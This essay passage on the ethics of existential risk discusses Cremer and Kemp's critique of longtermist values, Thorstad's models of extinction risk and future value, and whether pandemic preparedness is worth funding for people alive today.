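In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Their leader had taught that killing people could save the victims from their bad karma. People can arrive at such ideas without academic philosophy, but a respectable argument that the world would be better without humanity might encourage someone who already wants to hurt people. Such a person may not care that ending humanity could still be wrong even if the argument were correct.

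The risk that someone will act on the idea that human extinction would be good is a reason to write about it carefully, but perhaps not a reason to avoid it. If the American samples in Coleman and colleagues' surveys are typical, nearly twenty million adults in the United States think extinction within a century would be good, and practically none of them has tried to bring it about. That is only partly reassuring, since one person with a sufficiently dangerous weapon could do enormous harm. But avoiding the subject wouldn't remove the idea, and it would leave people who meet the argument elsewhere without the objections to it.

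An inflated idea of humanity's worth can be dangerous too. Cremer and Kemp fear that people who value survival above almost everything else will excuse almost any measure to protect it. They discuss Bostrom's proposal that everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones, so that the police can stop anybody who is about to destroy civilisation. Bostrom meant this for a world where some invention makes mass destruction easy, but an aspiring dictator could ignore that condition. The fear of nuclear war has already led the United States to let the president alone order an attack that could kill tens of millions.

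### Who sets the values

Under the nineteenth-century "standard of civilisation", a few governments judged everyone else by their own habits. Cremer and Kemp argue that a small group's values have similarly shaped the study of existential risk, even though hardly anyone in the field proposes a test of worth. The approach they criticise combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism (the view that the best thing we can do is often whatever most benefits the distant future) and transhumanism (the view that there is value in becoming something more than human).

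Bostrom's definition of existential risk counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as a catastrophe. It would be a catastrophe under this definition if humanity lived fairly and sustainably on Earth for a billion years without major new inventions, even though many people would consider that future a great success.

Ord tries to avoid imposing a standard by leaving the question of what humanity's potential is to be worked out during the long reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't protect this potential first and define it later. For example, people who hope we will overcome our biological limits would see a long pause in technology as a threat to humanity's potential, while people who fear new weapons would see it as protection. Ord could answer that extinction would ruin almost any potential worth having. Cremer and Kemp largely agree about extinction, so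 their objection applies mainly to futures in which people survive.

Cremer and Kemp also show how unusual the field's values are. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, and only some of those would be total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association's members, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to debate which risks are worth taking, and ordinary citizens to approve policies before governments adopt them. They expect varied groups to make fewer mistakes than uniform groups of experts, and they doubt that voters would accept a plan that was likely to kill many of them.

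Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual view may still be correct. People who care a great deal about the distant future naturally study the threats to it, just as people who love birds run bird charities. The public does not need to vote on a bird charity's values unless the charity asks the government to close a harbour. Similarly, the public has a much stronger claim to decide about worldwide surveillance than about which risks a philosopher in Oxford writes about.

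A more serious difficulty is that voting leaves out many of those whose treatment is in question. A citizens' assembly of 150 people would probably include about 140 meat-eaters, but it could not include the animals they eat or anyone who will be alive in 2300. It might judge surveillance well but farming poorly. Democratic control can entrench the majority's standards, even though it protects people from those of a small group.

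### How much rests on the far future

Most disputes about worth concern people who don't exist yet, so how much these disputes matter in practice depends on how much of the case for preventing extinction rests on the far future. Thorstad thinks many writers greatly overestimate this part of the case. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of humanity's future is then *v*(1 - *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, but if the risk is 0.1 per cent, it is worth nearly a thousand.

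In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth while leaving later risks unchanged is worth a tenth of *v*, the value of one century of human life. This is true whether the risk falls from 20 to 18 per cent or from 2 to 1.8. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century of human life, because later centuries have their own risks. Thorstad argues that if extinction risk stays high, humanity probably has no long future to save. This is his reply to the common argument that extinction risk deserves enormous effort because it is so high.

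Reducing the risk is worth far more if the danger ends soon. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is again worth only about a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom will bring safety soon. He thinks settling other planets would help against asteroids but do much less against engineered diseases or hostile AI, though *Space settlement and the time of perils* disputes this. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. This reply is strong because even a small chance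 of lasting safety matters a lot. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the danger ends after two centuries, and otherwise it never ends, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.7 centuries in expectation. That is 17 times as much as in the simple model, though still far from astronomical.

Thorstad also questions the huge population figures. In *Three mistakes*, he cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. The eight billion people alive today would then be at least a fifth of all the people extinction would kill or prevent from existing. Birth rates could recover, so this projection is no more certain than the optimistic ones. But it shows how much the usual figures depend on a large population lasting a very long time.

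### Paying for pandemic preparedness

Thorstad tests his argument on a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by one per cent of its current level. They assumed that, without extinction, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. On one of their three estimates of the risk, the programme would cost between $18 and $50 for each year of life it saved. Thorstad recalculates the cost, assuming that the total extinction risk is 20 per cent per century and that the programme reduces the risk only in this century. The cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1 per cent per century, it would be between $1,800 and $5,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

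Even in Thorstad's version, most of the benefit goes to people who don't exist yet. If the eight billion people alive today have forty years left on average, they would lose 320 billion years of life in an extinction. That is about 0.003 per cent of the years at stake in the original calculation, and about 6 per cent of those in Thorstad's version with a 20 per cent risk.

But the programme would also help against lesser pandemics. Covid-19 killed at least seven million people but came nowhere near ending humanity. Suppose that spending $250 billion on vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill 50 million people, each with thirty years left to live. In expectation, the programme saves 150 million years of life at about $1,700 each. The best charities can save a year of life for much less, but many governments value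 one at tens of thousands of dollars. A government could therefore fund the programme for the sake of people now alive, whatever it thought about the distant future. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be worth funding for that reason alone.

Most views that make humanity's survival depend on its moral worth would make no difference to the decision whether to prevent a deadly pandemic. Someone who thinks it is wrong to have more children can still want to protect those already born. Someone who thinks humanity deserves to end can't expect a virus to kill only the guilty. People who want humanity to stay near the Sun until it is wiser need it to survive in the meantime. Even successionists such as Shiller, who want humanity to die out in comfort, have no reason to let anyone die of a preventable disease.

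The goodness condition could make a difference, but only on strict assumptions. Suppose the programme also lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and that an average year of future human life would do a tenth as much harm as a good year does good. If humanity would otherwise survive for another million years with a population of ten billion, that reduction in risk would do as much expected harm as losing a billion good years, far more than the 150 million years the programme saves. With Thorstad's risk of 20 per cent per century, the expected harm falls to about half a million years, and the programme is again clearly worth funding. His argument therefore weakens the pessimists' case as much as the optimists', because a short future can't contain an astronomical amount of happiness or misery.

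A pessimist who opposed the programme would also have to explain why her reasoning didn't apply to hospitals. If the average person does more harm to animals than his life is worth, then so does the average patient a surgeon saves. Hardly anyone who worries about factory farming concludes that surgeons should stop operating. Most people think that patients who would otherwise die have a claim to help that doesn't depend on what they eat, and people threatened by a pandemic would have the same claim.

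The priority condition matters most for the parts of the programme that mainly serve the distant future. If $5 billion of the money went to a sealed refuge in which 2,000 people could outlast any epidemic, it would leave out almost everyone now alive. The refuge's main value would be that its occupants could repopulate the Earth. Two ministers who agreed about the vaccines could therefore disagree about the refuge. One who expected the occupants' descendants to be as cruel as we are might spend the $5 billion on getting hens out of cages instead, while one who expected a wonderful future might build two refuges.
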